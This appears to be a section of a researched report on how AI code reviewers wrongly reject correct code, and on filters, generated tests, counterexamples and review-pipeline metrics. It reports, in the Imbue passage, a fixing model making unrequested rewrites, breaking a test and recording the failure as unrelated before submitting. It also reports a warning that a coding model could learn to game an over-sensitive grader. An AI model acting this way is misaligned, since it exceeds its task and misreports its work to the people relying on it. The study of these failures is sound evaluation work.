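| Repair | GPT-4o's test | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop that counts matching letters | `("kiwi", "i")` should give 2 | Both versions pass with the same outputs | Changes to "yes" |
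| A loop that stops before the last letter | `("kiwi", "i")` should give 2 | The original passes and the repair returns 1 | Changes to "yes" |
| A version that ignores capitals | `("Anna", "a")` should give 2 | The original returns 1 and the repair passes | Stays "no" |
| A loop that counts matching letters | `("Mississippi", "s")` should give 3 | Both versions return 4 and fail | The model judges again |

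With the "Anna" test, the filter confirms a wrong rejection. The requirement doesn't mention capitals, but the test and the repair both treat "A" and "a" as the same letter, so the repair appears to have fixed a fault.

GPT-4o has miscounted in the "Mississippi" test. The first new round shows the model that the code returned 4 when the test expected 3. If it counts the letters and finds that the test is wrong, it can answer "yes". If it takes 3 as correct, it may reject the function again, and after a second such round the "no" is final. Jin and Chen don't specify exactly what resolves a round. If the filter applied the other rules to the benchmark's test, it would accept `count_letter` without needing to ask the model again.

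The rules also don't cover cases where both versions pass the tests but behave differently. Suppose GPT-4o supplies "Anna" as an input without an expected output. The original returns 1 and the repair that ignores capitals returns 2, but both pass the "banana" test. Keeping the "no" here would reject the code over an invented requirement, but in other cases changing it to "yes" could dismiss a real fault that the tests miss. A developer could quickly decide by looking at the input and the two outputs.

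### The results for five models

Each cell gives the false rejection rate before and after filtering, then the false acceptance rate before and after, in per cent.

| Reviewer model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 → 23.2 / 0 → 1.8 | 88.7 → 40.0 / 0 → 0.4 | 57.5 → 27.5 / 5.0 → 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 → 5.8 / 7.8 → 6.4 | 30.1 → 10.2 / 11.1 → 10.2 | 20.0 → 12.5 / 22.5 → 22.5 |
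| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0 → 8.7 / 1.9 → 3.1 | 61.2 → 27.2 / 5.3 → 5.6 | 50.0 → 22.5 / 5.0 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 27.4 / 4.9 → 6.1 | 90.8 → 23.6 / 1.5 → 1.7 | 70.0 → 25.0 / 17.5 → 20.0 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 → 16.5 / 3.7 → 5.5 | 74.1 → 43.5 / 4.3 → 4.7 | 57.5 → 32.5 / 22.5 → 25.0 |

The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but never by more than 2.5 points, which is one program on QuixBugs.

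If nine in ten incoming programs were correct and filtering worked at the HumanEval rates, 36% of Gemini's remaining rejections would still be wrong, as would 45% of Claude's and 68% of GPT-4o's. With the Direct prompt, no model's share on HumanEval was below half.

However, this comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the Full prompt had itself raised the false rejection rate. With the Direct prompt, which asks only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs. With the Full prompt and the filter, it rejected 23.2% and 40.0%. A team using GPT-4o could have had about the same false rejection rate without running any code, by not asking for an explanation or a repair. For the other four models, the Full prompt with the filter produced fewer wrong rejections than the Direct prompt on all three collections.

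### What the benchmark's own tests contribute

A much simpler rule would be to run the benchmark's tests and accept whatever passes. That rule should reject almost none of the correct programs, because in this experiment they are the benchmark's reference solutions. It should also accept none of the faulty HumanEval programs, because Muennighoff and colleagues chose bugs that fail at least one test. The MBPP and QuixBugs tests are less thorough, so a few faulty programs might pass them.

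Jin and Chen do not report results for this rule, or for the filter with only GPT-4o's tests. Without results for the rule, we cannot credit the improvement to the repair or the generated tests. With the filter, average false rejection rates are still 16% to 29%, while the benchmark's tests alone should produce almost no false rejections, so the repair and generated tests probably made the results on correct code worse. They could still help catch faulty programs that pass weak tests, but the experiment does not measure this.

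The experiment also differs from real review, where a team would normally run any tests it trusts before asking for a review, and would want the reviewer to find what those tests miss. If passing those tests were enough to overturn a rejection, the reviewer could add nothing. For example, the HumanEval date function that treats every 31st as invalid passes all its original tests, so such a rule would overturn a correct rejection of it.

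### Where the remaining errors come from

After filtering, GPT-4o still rejected four in ten correct MBPP programs. If the reference solutions pass the benchmark's tests, most of these rejections must have survived in one of four ways. GPT-4o may have rejected the program without supplying a usable repair, so the filter never ran. It may have written a wrong test that the repair happened to pass, as with "Anna". Both versions may have failed a wrong test and kept the same verdict after the new rounds. Or both may have passed the tests but behaved differently. Jin and Chen do not report how many programs fell into each group.

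Wrong tests are common enough to explain many of the false rejections that remain after filtering. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each problem from its description. On both HumanEval and a cleaned-up MBPP, about 41% of these sets contained at least one wrong expected output. If GPT-4o's tests for the filter were equally unreliable, and every flawed set kept the filter from overturning a wrong rejection, GPT-4o's false rejection rates after filtering would be about 29% on HumanEval and 37% on MBPP. The observed rates are 23.2% and 40.0%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the MBPP editions differ.

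GPT-4o may have been at a particular disadvantage as a reviewer because it also wrote the tests. If it misread a requirement the same way each time, its verdict, repair and tests would all be consistent, and the reference solution would fail those tests. But Mistral Small had an even higher rate on MBPP after filtering, so this cannot be the only problem.

The increase in wrong acceptances on HumanEval is also puzzling. GPT-4o accepted none of the 164 faulty programs before filtering and three afterwards. Jin and Chen attribute such increases to faulty programs that pass limited tests. That is plausible for QuixBugs, but every faulty HumanEval program should fail the benchmark's tests, so the rules that change a "no" to "yes" should not apply. The model may instead have given a different answer in one of the new rounds.

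Gemini's results don't fit the description of the filter, which acts only on rejections and so can add wrong acceptances but not remove any. With the filter, Gemini's false acceptance rate fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval and from 11.1% to 10.2% on MBPP. The likely reason is that the filtered and unfiltered rates come from separate runs, since Jin and Chen placed the filter inside the review process instead of applying it to stored verdicts. In their main comparison, Gemini's false acceptance rate under the unfiltered Full prompt was 5.5% on HumanEval, so differences of this size can occur without a filter.

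Missing programs may also have contributed. Rates of 7.8% and 6.4% are impossible with all 164 HumanEval programs. The nearest possible rates are 7.3% and 7.9% for the first, and 6.1% and 6.7% for the second, so the calculations must have left out some programs, perhaps because a response was unusable. Neither problem could account for the large drops in false rejections, but both make the small changes in false acceptances hard to interpret.

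### Tests written by a model

Without a trusted test suite, someone or something has to work out what the code should do. A test consists of an input and a check on the output, called an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies. In 65 of them, a language model writes a check that another program runs, and in only 16 is the model itself the judge.

Models choose valid test inputs more reliably than they predict the correct outputs. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs for HumanEval were valid, and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. On MBPP, the figures were 94.8% and 85.6%. *Nexus* (2025) found that the expected output was at fault in 89% of the wrong tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote for HumanEval, and in 85% of those it wrote for MBPP.

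A small error rate per test becomes a much larger one when a program has to pass every test. If one in ten expected outputs were wrong at random, only about a third of ten-test sets would be free of errors. The actual share of error-free sets was 59%, because the mistakes cluster on problems that the model misunderstood. Even so, rejecting every program that failed any of GPT-4o's tests would reject about 41% of the reference solutions, more than GPT-4o rejected on either collection under the Direct prompt in 2026.

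On average, a flawed test set contained two or three wrong tests on HumanEval and three or four on MBPP. Rejecting only programs that fail most of their tests would therefore spare many correct programs, but it would miss bugs that affect only one or two of the test inputs.

False test failures can also lead a model to break working code. Chen and colleagues had models write programs, write tests for them and repair any programs that failed. On HumanEval and MBPP, a failed test was more likely to involve a correct program than a faulty one. After one round of repairs based on the details of failed tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct HumanEval programs fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. When the failures came from the benchmark's own tests, the share rose to 97.0%.

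In another condition, the prompt included the values of the variables at each stage of a run but not whether the program had passed. Claude's share hardly changed, at 93.9%, and GPT-4o's rose slightly on both collections. A reviewer could use these values to correct a mistake about what the code does without relying on a generated expected output.

The same principle suggests a version of the filter that needs no trusted tests. It would run the original and the repair on generated inputs and compare only their outputs. If the outputs always match, the repair made no difference on those inputs, so it does not support the rejection. This check needs valid inputs, which GPT-4o usually generates. It fails when the program is faulty and the repair leaves the fault in place, because the outputs match then too. Jin and Chen do not report results for this comparison alone.

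Writing the tests from the code instead of the requirement leads to the opposite error, accepting faulty code, because such tests tend to record what the program already does, including its mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests written from faulty code detected only about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. A model that writes tests to check a rejection should therefore see the requirement but not the program.

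Some false failures come from the test code itself. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examined eight checks written by StarCoder, an older open model. Those that wrongly failed correct code mostly contained unnecessary code or came from a prompt with too little context. One did not compile because it called a nonexistent method, `isSafe`. A filter should treat a failure like this as a broken test, not as evidence against the program.

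Developers may not notice wrong tests either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers are bad at telling whether a generated check is correct and too confident in their judgments.

### Checking a counterexample

Running the code can check what a counterexample says the program returns, but not what it says the program should return. A system could discard any rejection whose counterexample misstates the code's output. It could also require a working counterexample for every rejection, but this is safe only if the model can find one for most faulty programs. Early in 2025, models rarely managed this for difficult bugs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collected 324 faulty contest programs, preferring those that had passed many tests despite their mistakes and removing those that random inputs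 easily broke. It asked models to write a script that produced a failing input. Even with up to ten attempts to run code, the best models succeeded for fewer than 9% of the programs. Giving OpenAI's o3-mini a correct solution as well raised its rate only to 9.3%.

ARBITER, the judge trained by Deng and colleagues in 2026, found working counterexamples for 79.4% of the faulty programs on the harder problems in its test. This rate and the earlier one come from different sets of programs, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of progress. But when a search finds more of the faults, the lack of a counterexample is stronger evidence that a program is correct. Suppose that one incoming program in ten is faulty and that a system accepts every program without a working counterexample. If the search succeeds for 9% of the faulty programs and never produces a false counterexample, about 9.2%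 of the accepted programs will be faulty. If it succeeds for 79.4%, about 2.2% will be faulty.

The assumption that false counterexamples never occur is a large one. Sinha and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, could check each counterexample against a correct solution. When no correct solution is available, a counterexample with a wrong expected output can look successful.

### Properties and earlier versions

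In property-based testing, someone states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. This avoids having to predict the exact output for each input. For `count_letter`, the result can never exceed the length of the word, and writing the word twice in a row must double the count. Testers call the second rule a metamorphic relation because it links the outputs of related inputs.

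The doubling rule catches the faulty repair that stops before the last letter, because that version returns 2 for "banana" and 5 for "bananabanana", when the rule requires 4. The count doubles whether or not capitals matter, so the rule cannot settle that question. It won't reject `count_letter` for following one reasonable reading or catch a program that follows the wrong one.

A model can still invent a false property, such as requiring the letter to occur at least once, and then every correct program would fail. Jin and Chen suggest adding property-based tests and metamorphic relations to their filter but did not evaluate either.

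When the code under review changes an existing program, the earlier version can supply the expected outputs. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to changes that Meta's systems had marked as risky. In the more successful of its two approaches, a model infers what the change is meant to do and how it might go wrong. It plants matching bugs in copies of the old version, then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the copies with bugs. The system then runs these tests on the change. At least one test failed for 49 of 617 changes, or 7.9%.

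A failure shows only that the behaviour differs, which the developer may have intended. Other failures came from tests that required details irrelevant to correctness, such as a particular order of items or number of function calls. After automated and human screening, the researchers reported 41 failures to engineers. Eight were real bugs, four of them serious, and the other 33, about 80%, were false alarms.

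The researchers described each change in behaviour to engineers, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the change was intentional, instead of saying that the code was wrong. This let engineers dismiss these false alarms in at most a few minutes. A reviewer model could likewise ask about an ambiguous requirement, such as whether `count_letter("Anna", "a")` should return 1, instead of rejecting the function.

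### Reviewers that can run code

A model can also run code while it reviews. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 this ability and access to the full repository. GPT-5 then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it reviewed only the changed lines. Improvement on both measures indicates better judgement, not merely a different threshold for flagging problems.

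However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of running code from that of seeing the rest of the project. Even without running code, a reviewer that can look up a function has less reason to object that it might not exist. Trębacz and colleagues also found that further training for code review improved the results.

The ability to run code doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well, as ARBITER's poor results before training show.

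Running a check also cannot correct a mistaken idea of what the code should do. In the study by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could test its banking checker before submitting it, but the checker still enforced an incomplete list of permitted operations.

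## Wrong findings in automated review pipelines

In real projects, a reviewer model usually reviews a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that may touch many files. It posts findings, comments that each point to a supposed problem, and a developer or another model decides how to handle each one. Because one pull request can receive both right and wrong findings instead of a single yes-or-no verdict on one function, the false rejection rate does not apply directly. The usual measures are precision, which is the share of findings that are right, and the number of wrong findings per pull request.

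### What counts as a wrong finding

The clearest wrong findings are false claims about the code. In one example from *SWR-Bench*, a review tool warned that unpacking a variable in the astronomy library astropy could raise a type error. The change under review explicitly built that variable as a tuple, so unpacking it was safe.

Other findings are correct but unwanted. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool used at ByteDance. Following coding standards for the Go language, the tool objected to a bare number 100 in a program, and the developer marked the comment with a dislike. In a survey of 137 users, 15 complained about incorrect comments and 17 about correct but unnecessary ones.

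Some review comments are questions, so they are neither true nor false. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, found that questions made up 48% of the comments from Llama 2 and 65% of those from DBRX, both older open models, compared with 40% of human comments on the same project.

A request for more tests also differs from a false claim of a bug. "Add tests for negative amounts" can be good advice about code that already handles negative amounts correctly. A reviewer could make this request and still judge that the code meets its requirement, and running the code cannot refute the request. A false bug report can lead someone to change working code, which a request for tests should not do. If a benchmark counts both as false alarms, it overstates how often the reviewer judges correct code to be broken.

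### When a model acts on the findings

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, tested what happens when a second model carries out a reviewer's suggestions. One model wrote a change for a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a reviewer commented on it, and the second model addressed the comments without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests. Imbue makes Vet, the review tool in the main experiment, so it was partly judging its own product.

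Imbue ran Vet on 15 changes that already passed all their tests, to measure the harm to working code separately. Vet raised issues on eight of them. Six of the eight were requests for tests, and Imbue describes the other two as real issues or potential edge cases. Vet therefore falsely reported a bug in at most two of the 15 changes, and perhaps in none, since code that passes SWE-Bench Pro's tests can still be faulty.

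One of the 15 changes no longer passed after the fixing stage. With so few changes, the true breakage rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%.

In Imbue's opening example, a reasonable review finding led to broken code. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how qutebrowser, a web browser, reads colour percentages. Vet asked for regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model making the fixes, added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which nobody had requested, and this made an existing test fail. Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

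Longer comments made such edits larger. Imbue tested this with comments from Anthropic's Claude Code Review instead of Vet, either in full (over 6,000 characters) or cut to a summary of under 1,000. The table shows how many lines the fixing model changed.

| Fixing model | Full comments: average (largest) | Summaries: average (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 46 (343) | 19 (160) |
| Claude Opus | 11 (58) | 9 (52) |

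A few very large edits account for much of Sonnet's average. The experiment had 64 trials on 16 tasks, which suggests 16 trials per combination. Removing the largest edit from each group would lower Sonnet's averages to about 26 and 10 lines, leaving a smaller difference between them.

In one trial, the review found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code in a change to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines when given the summary, and the code still passed 16 of its 17 tests. With the full explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only eight tests. Imbue suggests that the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach.

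Imbue first told the fixing model to fix the issues identified. When Imbue told it instead to act only when confident, or to skip anything it could not fix safely, Sonnet made smaller edits and the severe regressions disappeared. Opus's behavior hardly changed. Imbue recommends leaving skipped problems to people, but does not report how many real problems Sonnet skipped.

The review stage also helped in another Ansible task, where every fixing model used the reviewer's comments to repair a change that had failed a hidden test. Across all tasks, however, the average score did not change significantly.

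### False alarms on clean changes

Fifteen changes are too few to estimate how often reviewers comment on code that has nothing wrong with it. *SWR-Bench* includes 500 clean pull requests and 500 that needed changes, all from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request counts as clean if its human reviewers asked for no changes and an automated search found no later fix for a fault it introduced. People then checked the labels.

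PR-Review, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest precision of the tools tested, but only 16.7% of its findings matched a problem that the human reviewers had raised. The published results combine clean and faulty changes but also list the faulty ones separately, so the rate for clean changes can be calculated. The tool posted about 1.30 findings per clean change and 1.34 per faulty change, so the number of findings gave a developer almost no indication of whether a change needed work.

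About 33% of the findings on faulty changes matched a known problem. Across the whole benchmark, which has equal numbers of clean and faulty changes, the figure is half that. It would be about 3% if nine in ten changes were clean.

Only about half of the unmatched findings concerned the code's behaviour. The others were about matters such as structure, naming or documentation. The benchmark counts every comment on a clean change as wrong, even a sensible suggestion that no human reviewer made. Of the 100 false findings about behaviour whose causes were described earlier, 16 were too vague to act on, such as advice to "verify" new logic, and another 17 treated a large edit as risky in itself.

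GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, found 36% of the known problems when it ran PR-Review, compared with 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also posted almost two unmatched findings per change, compared with 1.1 for Gemini.

### Filters in deployed tools

Companies that run these reviewers usually filter the findings before developers see them. Trębacz and colleagues give OpenAI's reasoning as a formula. With *p* for the chance that a finding is right, *S* for the cost it saves if right, *V* for the cost of checking it and *F* for the further damage if it is wrong, a finding is worth posting when

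*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

which is the same as

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A bug that would take an hour to deal with later is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 37.5% sure of it. For a bug that would take ten hours, about 5% is enough. A style problem that would take five minutes is never worth reporting, even if the reviewer is certain. Whether to report a finding therefore depends on how serious the problem is as well as how likely it is to be real.

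ByteDance's BitsAI-CR uses one model to find problems and another to decide whether to keep each comment. ByteDance tested it on 1,397 pieces of code, 630 of them clean. The second model raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% (54.5% to 67.1% in the paper's text) and lowered recall, the share of known problems found, from 45.5% to 39.8%. It removed about 39% of the wrong comments and 13% of the right ones. Among comments on code defects, as distinct from style and other matters, it removed about 59% of the wrong ones and 23% of the right ones. The evaluation was not independent, because ByteDance's Doubao model judged whether each comment was right, and both models in BitsAI-CR are trained versions of Doubao.

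The way ByteDance trained the second model affected how well it filtered comments. In a separate test on 400 comments, half of them correct, a version trained only to answer yes or no kept 78% of the correct comments and removed 55% of the incorrect ones. A version trained to answer and then give reasons kept 69% and removed 80%. That improvement is more than a stricter threshold would explain, even though the model still answered before giving its reasons. ByteDance chose this version partly because a third one, which reasoned before answering, took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7.

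ByteDance's own annotators check a sample of the comments the system makes in daily use. By their count, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75% over 18 weeks, as the company added review rules, the second model and new training data. ByteDance reports no recall for this period, so the number of bugs the system missed is unknown.

The loss can be much larger. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar check on past changes at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Each change had introduced a fault that cost the company money. A validator model re-read the code and scored each comment on whether it was a nitpick, whether the problem was real and how serious the problem was. The system then dropped comments with low scores. The published percentages imply 45 faults.

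| Model | Faults found, without → with validator | False alarm rate (%), without → with validator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14 → 9 | 87.8 → 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 → 1 | 84.4 → 37.0 |
| Mistral Large | 12 → 12 | 91.1 → 87.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 18 → 12 | 91.2 → 90.6 |
| Command R+ | 9 → 2 | 93.0 → 85.0 |

Mistral Large lost no faults, while Qwen2 lost a third of them with almost no reduction in false alarms. The large drop for Llama 3.1 70B is misleading, because the false alarm rate is apparently averaged over all changes, and a change without comments counts as zero. In another configuration, the same model with a validator mostly stopped commenting and found none of the 45 faults, yet its false alarm rate fell from 88% to 47%.

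**Confidence cut-offs at Uber.** *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a system at Uber in which a second model gives each review comment a confidence score. Uber sets separate cut-offs for each programming language, type of comment and specialised reviewer, which follows the cost formula more closely than a single cut-off would. It also suppresses whole categories that developers have rarely valued, such as remarks on readability. Engineers who rated comments marked 75% of them as useful, but a useful comment is not necessarily correct, and the engineers who gave ratings may not be typical. Uber also measures precision and recall on a collection of changes with known problems, but does not publish the values or say how many comments about real bugs the filters remove.

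Anthropic's *Code Review*, an add-on for its coding tool Claude Code, scores findings from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. This filter helps only if findings with higher scores are more often correct. In a talk about uReview summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker warned that a model can confidently give an incorrect review.

**Verification and repository access.** Anthropic also runs a larger review service, the one whose comments Imbue gave to its fixing models. Several agents search for different kinds of problems, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a further step checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so this doesn't establish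 a precision of 99%. If they marked only one wrong finding in ten, almost 10% of the findings could be wrong. Anthropic does not report how many real bugs the verification step discards.

The same announcement reports findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. It doesn't report how many of these changes were clean.

OpenAI trains its reviewer for precision and also gives it the repository access and code execution described earlier. Experienced engineers rated review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that comments from GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for coding and review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange. They also found that instructions to the reviewer can adjust this trade-off,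 from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible.

OpenAI filters less strictly during training. Trębacz and colleagues consider an over-sensitive reviewer acceptable when it grades code that another model is learning to write, because no developer has to read the false alarms. They warn that a coding model trained too hard to satisfy such a grader could learn to write overly cautious code.

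A pipeline can also use extra model passes to add findings instead of removing them. In *SWR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each change ten times and then merged the reports. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while precision, calculated from the published scores, stayed at about 17%. Because the tool posted more than twice as many findings at the same precision, unmatched findings also rose, from about 0.65 to 1.4 per change. This finds more bugs but doesn't help a developer who already receives too many false alarms.

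A reviewer from another company may find different problems. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. Every item contained errors, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on clean work. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because he could not confirm that the recorded findings were unedited model output.

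### Comments that developers act on

Having people judge every finding is expensive, so companies often measure how many comments lead to a code change instead. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that developers incorporated. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports a similar measure for more than 54,000 comments at Atlassian.

| Reviewer | Tool's comments acted on | Human comments acted on | What counts |
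|---|---|---|---|
| uReview (Uber) | 65% | 51% | Five new reviews of the final code do not repeat the comment |
| OpenAI's reviewer | 52.7% | not reported | The author addresses the comment with a code change |
| RovoDev (Atlassian) | 38.7% | 44.5% | Engineers resolve the comment in the code |
| BitsAI-CR (ByteDance, Go code) | 26.7% | 35–46% | A later commit changes a flagged line |

The definitions differ too much for a ranking. Even Uber's comparison with its own engineers is unequal, because it counts a human comment only if the author also considered it a bug.

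All these measures can count a wrong finding as a success. At ByteDance, a developer may change the line a false comment flagged while rewriting the function for another reason. At Uber, the comment may not reappear in later reviews. If each of five new reviews had an independent 20% chance of repeating a comment, all five would omit it about a third of the time, and the system would record the problem as addressed although nobody had touched the code. False findings that the reviewer repeats inconsistently would be miscounted this way most often. A developer may also act on a false finding because a small edit takes less time than disputing it.

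Developers may also ignore correct findings because the problem is minor, belongs in a later change or would take too long to fix. ByteDance's figures suggest that ease of repair matters. Developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors but only 18.9% of those about errors in algorithms or business logic. The logic comments may have been wrong more often, but spelling mistakes are also much easier to confirm and correct.

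The share of comments developers act on can also fail to follow precision over time. During the first ten weeks of ByteDance's records, precision improved while this share stayed near 15%. It peaked at 26.7% after the company began removing poorly performing rules, including some that produced accurate comments developers ignored. Removing these rules is a sensible way to reduce unwanted comments, but part of the rise reflects a change in what the tool comments on rather than more accurate reviewing.

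The rate is even less informative when a model makes the changes. Trębacz and colleagues note that code authors often used Codex to address the reviewer's comments. In a pipeline like Imbue's, which originally instructed the model to fix every issue, a model that followed the instruction would act on false findings as well as true ones.
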